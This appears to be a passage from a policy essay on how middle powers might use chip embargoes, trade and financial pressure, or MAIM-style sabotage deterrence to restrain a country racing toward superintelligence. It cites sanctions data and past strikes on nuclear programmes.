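The assumption about efficiency matters most for the machine embargo, because a factory that gets no new machines can still switch to better chip designs. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65 percent in one quarter of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than three months earlier.

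ASML's plans also suggest that new machines account for only a small part of the growth in computing power. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. Both increases together would mean 69 percent more machines a year, while computing power is supposed to grow more than sixfold over the same period. Most of the growth would have to come from better chips and from factories that give AI a larger share of their output. If these kept chip output growing by 30 percent a year despite the embargo, the leader would have 82 percent of its expected stock after one year and 54 percent after two.

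Gains in efficiency would also soften the effect of a complete halt in chip supplies, though by less. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from newer chips, which the leader would no longer get, but better software would still let it do more with the chips it had.

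### Who else would be hit

These figures compare the leader with what it would otherwise have had, but a government that fears domination cares more about how the leader compares with everyone else. If American AI computing power did not grow for a year while everyone else's grew 2.52-fold, the American share of the world total would fall from 72 percent to about half. If the embargo stopped everyone's growth, that share would stay at 72 percent and the embargo would not help such a government.

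The suppliers would find it hard to hit only the leader. If the Netherlands refused to ship EUV machines to the United States, it would hurt Intel and Micron and delay the factories that Washington hopes will reduce its dependence on Taiwan. But TSMC would go on making Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so American data centres would be barely affected for years. To restrict the data centres' supply of chips, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC's Taiwanese factories too. TSMC is ASML's largest customer, and Taiwan is one of the few governments that a chip coalition could not do without.

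The current shortage of machines makes a selective embargo cheaper for ASML than it would normally be. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that the company cannot meet existing demand. Another buyer would therefore quickly take any machine that Intel did not get. But that buyer would probably be TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix, all of which supply American AI companies, and this would weaken the embargo.

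Taiwan could target the United States more precisely, because it could refuse to export finished AI chips to American buyers and still sell them to Europe and Japan. But American companies also own data centres abroad, and resellers could send chips on to the United States. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, despite American controls. A Taiwanese embargo would leak in the same way, and Taiwan would have to police it without Washington's help. Taiwan would also be cutting off the country it relies on for protection against China.

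Stewart also reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, so a general shortage would hurt China more. An embargo on the United States alone would instead help China catch up. Some middle powers might welcome two leaders of similar strength, but Japan and South Korea, as China's neighbours, probably would not.

If China were the leader, the same suppliers would have American support and face a more vulnerable target. But they have already used much of their leverage. ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines to China, so the Dutch cannot threaten to stop those sales. They could still withhold older lithography machines and servicing, and South Korea could withhold memory. The Dutch restrictions would be expensive for ASML, which made 33 percent of its sales in China in 2025, according to Bruegel. Promising to lift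 existing restrictions might work better than threatening new ones, though Washington would have to agree.

### American parts, software and customers

ASML's monopoly does not give the Dutch government full control over EUV machines. Casteels points out that an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American company Cymer, develops and builds the light source in every machine. If the US government stopped exports of the light source, ASML could not finish any EUV machines.

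Washington can also use its Foreign Direct Product Rule to control goods made abroad that rely on American technology or software. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, could extend this control to any chip-making machine with a single American part, and the Dutch government called such control over ASML unacceptable, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

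The other suppliers have similar weaknesses. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American chip-making equipment, and their customers design chips mostly with American software. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American companies. ASML earns less than one percent of its revenue in Europe, according to Casteels, so European governments could not replace lost American and Asian orders by buying the machines themselves. The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe’s chip sector facing a bleak future* (2026) describes a study in which two European research institutes warn that this dependence on American technology is growing.

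Bruegel's analysts nevertheless see ASML as a source of strength. They argue that Europe should try to be indispensable rather than self-sufficient. Other powers would then need its cooperation and have a commercial interest in its stability, and Europe could threaten to retaliate if they cut off exports to it. American controls on lithography exports to China, for example, work only if the Dutch cooperate. Casteels replies that the dependence is unequal, because the Netherlands has far fewer substitutes for American markets and parts than the United States has for Dutch consent.

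Casteels is right that Washington could hold out longer in an open confrontation. It could stop ASML's production within months, whereas a Dutch machine embargo might take a year or more to affect American computing power. But an American attack on ASML would also reduce the future supply of Nvidia's chips, which gives Washington a reason to avoid the confrontation and may be enough to protect Dutch interests in smaller disputes. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, argues similarly from the American side that the United States must offer its allies a stake in new technology if it wants to outcompete China. However, mutual dependence is unlikely to be enough to protect allies when permanent dominance is at stake.

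The Dutch government would also be acting largely alone. EU countries follow common rules on exports of sensitive goods, but each decides which licences to grant. CFG's *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* warns that this leaves individual states vulnerable to outside pressure, and recommends coordinating the decisions at EU level. Bruegel agrees that this would spread the risk, but notes that national intelligence services hold much of the necessary information. It suggests that governments consult each other and receive an opinion from the European Commission, but keep the final decision. This would make it harder to single out the Netherlands, but would not oblige other member states to share the losses from American retaliation.

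So far the Dutch have restricted ASML's exports only under American pressure. European officials insist that they are not considering using their chokepoints as weapons, although CEPA's *Europe doubles down on semiconductor strengths* reports that they acknowledge that they could. Such assurances give a leader in AI little reason to expect an embargo.

### Boekestijn's proposal

In December 2026, the Dutch historian and former member of parliament Arend Jan Boekestijn made one of the most explicit calls to use ASML against the United States. *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* ("Europe must try to force reciprocity from the US") (Boekestijn, 2026) proposes giving the United States no more ASML machines unless Europe gets access to the most advanced American models. Boekestijn is responding to the June cut-off of Anthropic's models. He fears that European companies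 without such models would fall further behind and eventually move their research to the United States.

Boekestijn proposes a deal in which Europe would receive the best American models and AI chips, and the United States would keep its access to ASML's machines, including maintenance and upgrades. The two sides would also jointly restrict exports to China. He also wants Europe to build its own models, data centres and chip factories, but does not expect these to be enough for it to catch up.

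He raises most of the objections himself. EU law allows retaliation against economic coercion, but he thinks refusing to supply certain models would not meet the law's definition of coercion. Dutch export law offers no basis for commercial retaliation either. President Trump could hit back through Cymer. An embargo could harm Asian allies, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and the United States might start developing its own EUV machines, as China is trying to do. Boekestijn concludes that ASML is a corporate monopoly but not a fully European one.

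The legal problem is the most immediate. The Dutch government would have to pass a new law or argue that losing frontier models threatens national security. That argument has some basis, since Boekestijn expects the loss to weaken Europe's defence and cybersecurity, but a court might see it as a pretext. The threat of an American EUV machine is less urgent because building one would take so long. But an embargo would give American companies a strong reason to start, and lifting it would not remove that reason.

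His demand is more likely to succeed than a demand to stop building superintelligence because it is much more modest. Washington would lose little by selling models to allies, and American companies would earn money from it, so a moderate threat might be enough. But the June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and Europe would now be threatening an embargo to guarantee access that it mostly already has. It might do better with a narrower warning that ASML will suspend upgrades and servicing for American factories if Washington cuts off the models again. That would be deterrence rather than compellence, and the Dutch would lose nothing as long as it worked.

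Servicing also suits the exchange better than machines do. Washington can withdraw access to a model overnight, but ASML cannot take back a machine it has delivered. If Europe traded machines for access, it would have less to withhold after each delivery. ASML has to provide servicing continually, so either side could stop at any time, and both would have a continuing reason to keep the bargain.

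If Washington refused the deal, Boekestijn proposes that Europe open secret talks with China and trade some ASML machines for critical minerals. He would exclude machines that could give the Chinese military the fastest chips. This would be more attractive to ASML than an embargo because the company would gain sales instead of losing them. But ASML would still need American parts to build the machines, and Washington would have even more reason to withhold those parts. Boekestijn admits that the Dutch government is far from ready for such a step.

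## Trade, market and financial pressure, and what it has achieved

The Dutch hold over lithography is an extreme case of a common pattern in the world economy. Money, data and goods tend to pass through a few heavily connected hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can use it against everyone who depends on it. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this weaponized interdependence, which Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

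### Watching a hub and closing it

According to Farrell and Newman, a government can use a network hub to watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or to cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give it orders. In 2019 the United States could make internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions that could order them to cut another state out of the network. In financial messaging it could do both, provided its allies agreed.

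Export licensing can disrupt supply chains and also show a government which foreign companies depend on its country's products. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, China's controls on critical minerals have done both. If the Dutch government required licences for ASML's spare parts, it would learn much the same about American chip factories.

A smaller state may not be able to keep control of a hub it hosts. Belgium hosts SWIFT, the company that carries payment messages between the world's banks. In 2012 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and SWIFT complied. In 2018, after the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran, European governments wanted the banks to stay connected, but SWIFT suspended many of them because Washington had threatened it with sanctions. A middle power can therefore use a hub against the leader only if the leader cannot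 replace it quickly and cannot put more pressure on the company that runs it than the host government can.

Scholars also disagree about how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expect the imbalances to shrink as others build connections that bypass the hub, while Farrell and Newman, who criticise their liberal account, think the imbalances endure. Both could be right about chips, since a hub that survives for decades in peacetime may lose customers soon after a government first uses it as a weapon.

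### Closing markets to the leader's AI

Middle powers have far more weight as customers than as AI developers. They could ban American AI services, tax them, or exclude them from public contracts. Some of this is already happening on a small scale, and Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) covers one example.

Middle powers have less market leverage over US AI companies than user numbers suggest. Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum* cites estimates that nearly 90 percent of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada. But The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that foreign users are worth much less to advertisers. Pinterest, for example, earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Anthropic's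 Claude models came from outside the United States in September 2025, but Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) puts the foreign share of Anthropic's revenue that year at only about a third.

In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If foreign customers still provide a third of its revenue, a boycott by all of them would cost the company about $15 billion a year. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over a decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of this. These fixed commitments average roughly $41 billion a year, so the lost sales would equal more than a third of them.

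But those commitments also weaken the threat. Anthropic would have to pay for the chips whether or not foreigners used them, and could use the idle ones for research or to serve American customers, who already want more computing power than they can get. A boycott could therefore speed up the project it was meant to stop, at least until the money ran short. Washington could also cover the lost revenue if it regarded the project as vital.

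No coalition would include every foreign customer. If the EU accounted for a third of Anthropic's foreign sales, it could cut the company's sales by about $5 billion a year on its own. European companies would then lose the same models that Boekestijn fears losing to an American cutoff.

The large technology companies that finance much of American AI have more to lose. Alphabet, Google's parent, earns about half its revenue outside the United States, and Microsoft nearly half. A government that shut out their cloud services and office software would hurt them badly, but it would also disrupt its own hospitals, banks and ministries. Bosticco describes Europe as both a vast market for American technology and a coproducer of it, so European suppliers would suffer too.

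Closing markets would put less pressure on China. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers lose little when a foreign government bans them. Europe's leverage over Beijing comes from trade in goods. According to the Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, China agreed in October 2026 to moderate its exports of hybrid cars to Europe and to make its rare-earth licences more predictable. These are ordinary trade concessions that did not require Beijing to give up anything in AI.

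### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is the EU's broadest legal tool for economic retaliation. The table sets out its procedure under *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023).

| Step | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine whether a foreign measure is coercion | The European Commission, on its own initiative or at someone's request | 4 months |
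| Make a formal finding of coercion | The Council of member states, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate, and assess whether to respond | The Commission | 6 months |
| Choose countermeasures | The Commission, after a committee of member states votes | None |
| Bring them into force | The Commission | 3 months |

A qualified majority means at least 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population (Sidley, *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update*, 2026). If the committee fails to reach a majority for or against the countermeasures, the Commission can only revise them or take them to an appeal committee.

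If every step takes the maximum time allowed, the procedure lasts about 15 months. At the growth rate assumed for the chip embargo, the leader's computing power would more than triple in that time. The EU can move faster. WilmerHale's *The EU Anti-Coercion Regulation* (2024) cites an estimate by Bernd Lange, who steered the law through the European Parliament, that the procedure would take about six months. In urgent cases, the Commission can also skip the final warning to the foreign government.

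The countermeasures include tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, limits on services and investment, loss of access to European capital markets, and suspension of intellectual property rights. Dutch law provides no way to withhold ASML's machines, but the EU's power to restrict exports might.

But two provisions make the Instrument poorly suited for use against an AI project. It applies only when a foreign state restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to change a decision by the EU or one of its members. An American company that trains a superintelligence at home does not meet that condition. The response also may not exceed the injury to the EU, so the EU could not impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of dominance. A penalty that large would require either a new law or foreign-policy sanctions, which all 27 governments must approve.

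The Instrument would be more useful for protecting other measures from retaliation. If the EU taxed American AI services and Washington imposed tariffs to make it repeal the tax, those tariffs would come close to the legal definition of coercion. President Trump has already threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that plan digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*) and tariffs over a fine on Google (Digital Journal, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026).

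Member states might not vote to use it. The Global Trade Policy Observatory has counted 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU countries since 2016. The broadest affected only seven countries, and twelve members do not appear in the data. A finding of coercion therefore always needs votes from governments that were not hit and that might suffer from retaliation. The Observatory proposes letting the Commission make the finding while governments keep control over the response.

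The Instrument may have some effect even when it isn't used. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, and President Macron of France called for the EU to prepare the Instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days. But share prices had fallen sharply, the EU had other retaliation ready, and NATO's secretary general had offered him a way to back down, so it is unclear how much the Instrument contributed.

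### Selling assets and withholding capital

Foreigners held about $31 trillion of American shares and bonds in mid-2024, according to US Treasury data. In late 2025 they held more than $9 trillion of US government debt. Investors in Japan held about $1.2 trillion of that debt, more than investors in any other country. Norway's state fund is worth about $2 trillion and has large stakes in American technology companies.

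A large sale of US Treasury bonds would push down their prices and raise the interest Washington pays on new borrowing. Some evidence suggests that Washington would respond to this pressure. In April 2025, bond prices fell after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and within a week he had paused many of them for 90 days. The next month, Japan's finance minister said Japan could use its Treasury bonds as leverage in trade talks, but said two days later that it was not planning to sell them.

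Japan has good reasons not to sell its US government bonds. If a sale drove prices down by 5 percent, Japanese investors would lose $60 billion on a holding of $1.2 trillion, and the yen would probably rise, which would hurt Japanese exporters. The US central bank could also buy the bonds Japan sold. In most other countries, US assets belong largely to private investors, and a government would need new legal powers to make pension funds sell. Financial pressure works best against a state that urgently needs foreign money, as Britain did in 1956, when the United States blocked its access to emergency loans until it agreed to leave Suez.

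Withholding new investment from AI companies would be easier but would achieve less. In June, Fortune (2026) listed state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers, alongside Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such funds can help a young company grow, but a large one has other sources of money. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. Selling existing shares to other investors takes no money out of the company, but it lowers the share price, which makes later fundraising more expensive.

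### Taking over data centres and companies

A government can also act against property on its own territory. Ereli (2026) argues in *The Compute Hierarchy* that states with plentiful energy and suitable land can gain bargaining power by hosting data centres. The host could cut the electricity, refuse permits for expansion, or take over the site and use its chips.

According to Epoch AI's figures, even if American companies owned all the AI computing power outside the United States and China, and every host country shut it down on the same day, the United States would lose only a fifth of the computing power it controls. The companies would also stop building abroad. A host country therefore has more leverage while a company is still deciding where to expand, or has spent heavily on an unfinished site, than after seizing one.

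Seizing a company gives more leverage if the company has something the leader can't get elsewhere. But much of a technology company's value lies in staff who can leave, data they can copy, and factories in other countries. The Dutch government discovered this with Nexperia, one of the four cases below.

### How often economic and military threats work

Three datasets give a rough idea of how often such pressure succeeds. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007) covers 174 cases of sanctions. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got its way and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the product is 9 or more. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi updated in 2014, also includes sanctions that a government threatened but never imposed.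 Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* (2011) covers demands that states backed with threats of force.

| Dataset | Period | Cases | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | 174 | 34 percent |
| TIES | 1945–2005 | 1,412 | A third, or nearly half if negotiated settlements count |
| Sechser | 1918–2001 | 210 | 30 to 40 percent, depending on whether concessions after fighting count |

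Sanctions succeed more often when the demand is small. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions achieved modest policy changes, such as the release of a prisoner, about half the time. The success rate was about 30 percent for attempts to weaken a state's military or bring about some other major change, and about 20 percent for attempts to stop a military adventure.

Even these rates may be too high. Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in. His standard was strict because he excluded cases in which sanctions and force worked together, but that exclusion makes his figure relevant to a middle power that cannot use force against the leader.

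Selection biases the sanctions data in both directions. Governments that expect to give in often do so before sanctions are imposed, which leaves the most stubborn targets in the record and makes sanctions look weaker than they are. TIES, which also records threats, corrects for part of this, and its threats succeed more often than its imposed sanctions. It can't capture a leader that quietly drops a plan because it foresees trouble. Governments also tend to avoid making demands they expect the target to refuse, which makes sanctions look stronger. Few small states have tried to coerce a superpower over something vital, so the average success rate of past attempts is probably too optimistic for middle powers trying to contain an AI hegemon.

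Most senders in the sanctions data were also much larger than their targets. Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that targets resist powerful states because they expect further demands after the first concession, which suggests that weaker states have one advantage when they make demands. Washington would have less reason to fear further demands from the Netherlands alone, but more if a concession to the Dutch encouraged Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to make their own.

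### Four recent cases

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual export licences for three materials that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. South Korea bought more than 90 percent of its photoresist and polyimide from Japan. Tokyo cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls, but most observers connected the move to South Korean court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. In August, Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

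South Korea did not override its courts. It complained to the World Trade Organization, threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement, and paid companies to develop substitutes, while consumers boycotted Japanese goods. Chip production continued because Japan kept granting export licences. South Korean companies soon replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride, though they still bought most of their photoresist from Japan. In March 2023 a new South Korean president proposed compensating the victims through a domestic fund, and Japan lifted the controls. Japan thus got much of what it wanted after almost four years, but the change of government and a shared fear of China and North Korea probably mattered more than the controls.

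China's rare-earth controls worked much faster. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May. By then the two governments had agreed to cut their tariffs steeply, and in July Washington lifted new restrictions on chip-design software. In October, after Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, China announced far broader controls that would have covered products made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later, both sides suspended their October measures for a year, and Trump also halved a separate tariff.

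Beijing's demands and gains were both limited. The October truce left American controls on the most advanced AI chips in place. The US government took a stake in the main American rare-earth mining company and guaranteed it a minimum price, so the same threat may be weaker in future. According to SIPRI, China has since used its controls against Japan over remarks about Taiwan. SIPRI urges middle powers not to copy the practice because it is concerned that coercive export controls will damage the agreements that limit the spread of weapons.

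In the Nexperia dispute, a middle power took control of a company and then retreated. Nexperia, which makes simple, cheap chips for cars, has its headquarters in the Netherlands but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, so it used a 1952 law to give itself power to block the company's decisions. A Dutch court then suspended him and removed Wingtech's control of the shares. American officials had warned The Hague that the company was likely to face American export restrictions as long as he stayed.

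China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Although the Netherlands had legal authority over the company's headquarters, China controlled this factory, and customers could not do without it. Within weeks, Honda had cut production in North America and other carmakers were warning of stoppages. Beijing began to allow exports again in November, after its truce with Washington, and the Dutch government suspended its order. But the court's measures stayed in force, and the Dutch and Chinese parts of the company kept fighting over supplies and control.

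Taiwan's attempt was the shortest. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it to leave Pretoria, the capital. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exports of 47 chip-related products to South Africa would soon require approval. Two days later it suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for talks. Taiwan got the talks, but its office did not regain its former status. South Africa buys few chips directly from Taiwan, so the measure would have done little economic harm to either side. Still, it was a rare instance of Taiwan openly using chips for political pressure.

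### A prize that no great power has given up

In these cases, only China, itself a great power, made another great power give way. A middle power would find China's threat hard to match, because the shortage hit factories within weeks, American companies had few other suppliers, and Beijing could bear the retaliation. Even then, Washington gave up only things it could take back. A government can quickly reimpose a tariff or a blacklist, but if it stops an AI project while a rival continues, it may never recover its lead.

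Attempts to stop nuclear programmes are a closer parallel, since the target has to forgo a weapon it believes will secure its survival. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes, and both depended on it too heavily to refuse. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works mostly by discouraging dependent states from starting a programme, so the states that do start are less vulnerable to sanctions. The Soviet Union and China also went ahead, and economic pressure has never made a great power abandon the bomb.

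By this standard, the 30 percent success rate for major demands overstates the chance of getting Washington or Beijing to stop building superintelligence. Both depend less on any middle power than South Korea did on the United States, and both would see more at stake. The success rate of about one half for modest demands is a more reasonable guide for allies seeking continued access to models or notice before a cutoff. For anything larger, they would need to inflict far greater losses or find a way to disable the project.

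## Sabotage and attacks on data centres

The best-known plan for disabling an AI project is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime between superpowers that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* lists responses ranging from espionage and hacking to open hostilities. Several middle powers spy and hack well, but hardly any could risk open hostilities against the United States.

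### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state falling behind in AI will act before the leader's project succeeds, because it will see a threat to its survival whether the leader dominates it or loses control of the AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is most concerned with fully automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". It describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of it would fit into one year. The paper argues that a state that did this at full speed would probably lose control.

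They also argue that attacking such a project is much easier than protecting it. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and be hard to cool or expand. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the leader values.

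The table shows their ladder of responses. The last column is a rough judgement of which middle powers have the means to act against the United States, whether or not they are willing to.

| Step | What the attacker does | Middle powers with the means |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the project is doing | Several, including Britain, France, Israel and Russia |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly makes training fail or produce a worse model | Probably the same states |
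| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centres or their power supply | Russia, perhaps Britain, France and Israel |
| Physical attack | Damages data centres or power plants | Russia, and in principle Britain and France; others only near home |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Russia |

Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to produce a stalemate that lasts until states can verify each other's AI projects. To keep the stalemate stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also say states should improve their cyber capabilities so that they don't have to resort to missiles, build data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site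 complies, would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

That last recommendation would require the leader to stay vulnerable. The United States might accept this if China did the same, but it would have little reason to do so for the sake of France or Japan.

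### When the threat comes from a weaker state

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state leading in AI should expect sabotage if any rival finds its project unacceptable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that recursive AI self-improvement would give even the leader's allies reason for grave concern, since they too would suffer from a loss of control. In IAPS's analysis of MAIM, Oscar Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot compete in AI by other means.

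But between a superpower and a middle power, the vulnerability would not be mutual. Most middle powers have no frontier project for the leader to disable, so Washington would retaliate against something else, such as their trade, their banks or their defence guarantees. They also have less to offer in a negotiation. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China slowed its own AI development in return, and the Netherlands has no comparable project to slow.

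An alliance with the United States makes sabotage of American AI projects easier to carry out but makes the threat of it less credible. Britain, for example, shares intelligence with the United States and has many citizens working in American AI companies. If it used those connections against an American project and Washington found out, it could lose the intelligence partnership that much of its security depends on. A British threat of sabotage would therefore be hard to believe, at least while Britain feared Russia more than American AI.

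A middle power could try to avoid retaliation by hiding its role. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage can deter by itself. This is true of the general risk, but an anonymous saboteur can only slow a project down. It cannot make a demand or promise to stop once the leader complies. Washington might also blame China, which could start a war between the superpowers even if the middle power wanted to prevent one.

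Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three premises. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Their product is about 25 percent. If an allied middle power were just as likely to expect disempowerment, but had only a 10 percent chance of causing such a delay and a 20 percent chance of making Washington back down, its chance of restraining the United States would be 1.4 percent. The two lower figures are invented, but moderate doubts at each step are enough to make success very unlikely.

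### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Delaney notes that influential people in China are less convinced than their American counterparts that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that spy agencies need little excuse to watch foreign AI projects or prepare to disrupt them. This is a good answer for China and Russia but a weaker one for Japan or the Netherlands, whose agencies mostly look for threats elsewhere and rely on American intelligence to find them.

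Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives the leader little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state is about as badly off if it halts a project as if a rival disables it, since it loses the project either way. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the leader values success at 100 and the project costs 5. It will carry on unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 95 percent chance of working. If the chance is 30 percent, which would be high for a middle power, carrying on still has an expected value of 65.

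Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a leader determined to race. It could steer the leader away from the riskiest methods, such as recursion, and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. They also think that no state would in practice race at all costs once it expected rivals to keep escalating. The first reply is sound, but such a threat would slow or redirect a project rather than stop it. The second depends on the higher steps of the escalation ladder, which most middle powers can't reach.

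How long a delay would last is also in dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that deterrence could slow AI but not halt it permanently. Much progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which sabotaging a large data centre does not stop, and developers may eventually not need large data centres to go beyond today's frontier. The delay would give safety researchers more time, but states in a standoff might also train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power.

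A leader could also disperse its computing power or move it underground. Delaney replies that computing power is currently very concentrated, and that protecting it would take enough time and money to let a rival catch up. Defending against hackers may be easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that an advanced project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. They also observe that even states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, even in wartime. If hacking stopped working, a superpower could still threaten missile strikes, but most middle powers would have no credible threat left.

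The most serious objection is that MAIM could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a state might wrongly conclude that its rival was training a dangerous system and fire missiles at the data centre. They add that the regime works only if all the main governments already believe in it, because a government that doesn't expect sabotage may mistake it for ordinary aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings would reduce them. They see sabotage as a defence against the bid for dominance, which they consider the aggressive act.

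A race without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could also lead to war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether such a race would be more dangerous than MAIM. But a middle power has an additional reason to hold back from sabotage. Washington would hesitate to fight China over a damaged data centre because China could devastate American cities, whereas it could punish a country without nuclear weapons at far less risk.

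### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for one state destroying another's technology before it becomes a weapon. The table lists eight of the best-known campaigns.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–44 | Allied forces and Norwegian saboteurs | Germany's supply of heavy water from Norway | Germany lost most of the supply; its bomb project was already far behind |
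| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Reactor destroyed; Iraq started a larger secret programme |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Bushehr reactors, Iran | Heavy damage; work stopped for years |
| 1991 | US-led coalition | Iraq's nuclear sites | Bombing missed much of the programme; inspectors later dismantled it |
| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona reactor, Israel | Missiles missed |
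| 2007 | Israel | Reactor in eastern Syria | Reactor destroyed; Syria did not rebuild it |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran's enrichment sites | Severe damage; a new war began eight months later |

In five of the eight attacks, the attacker was clearly stronger, at least in the air. Iran and Iraq were roughly equal when they bombed each other's reactors. Only Iraq's attack on Dimona came from a much weaker side, and it failed.

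The strike on Syria was the clearest success. Syria's nuclear programme depended on one unfinished reactor, which it was building in secret with North Korean help. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating. A leading AI power could rebuild far more easily and would find it much harder to ignore an attack on its own soil.

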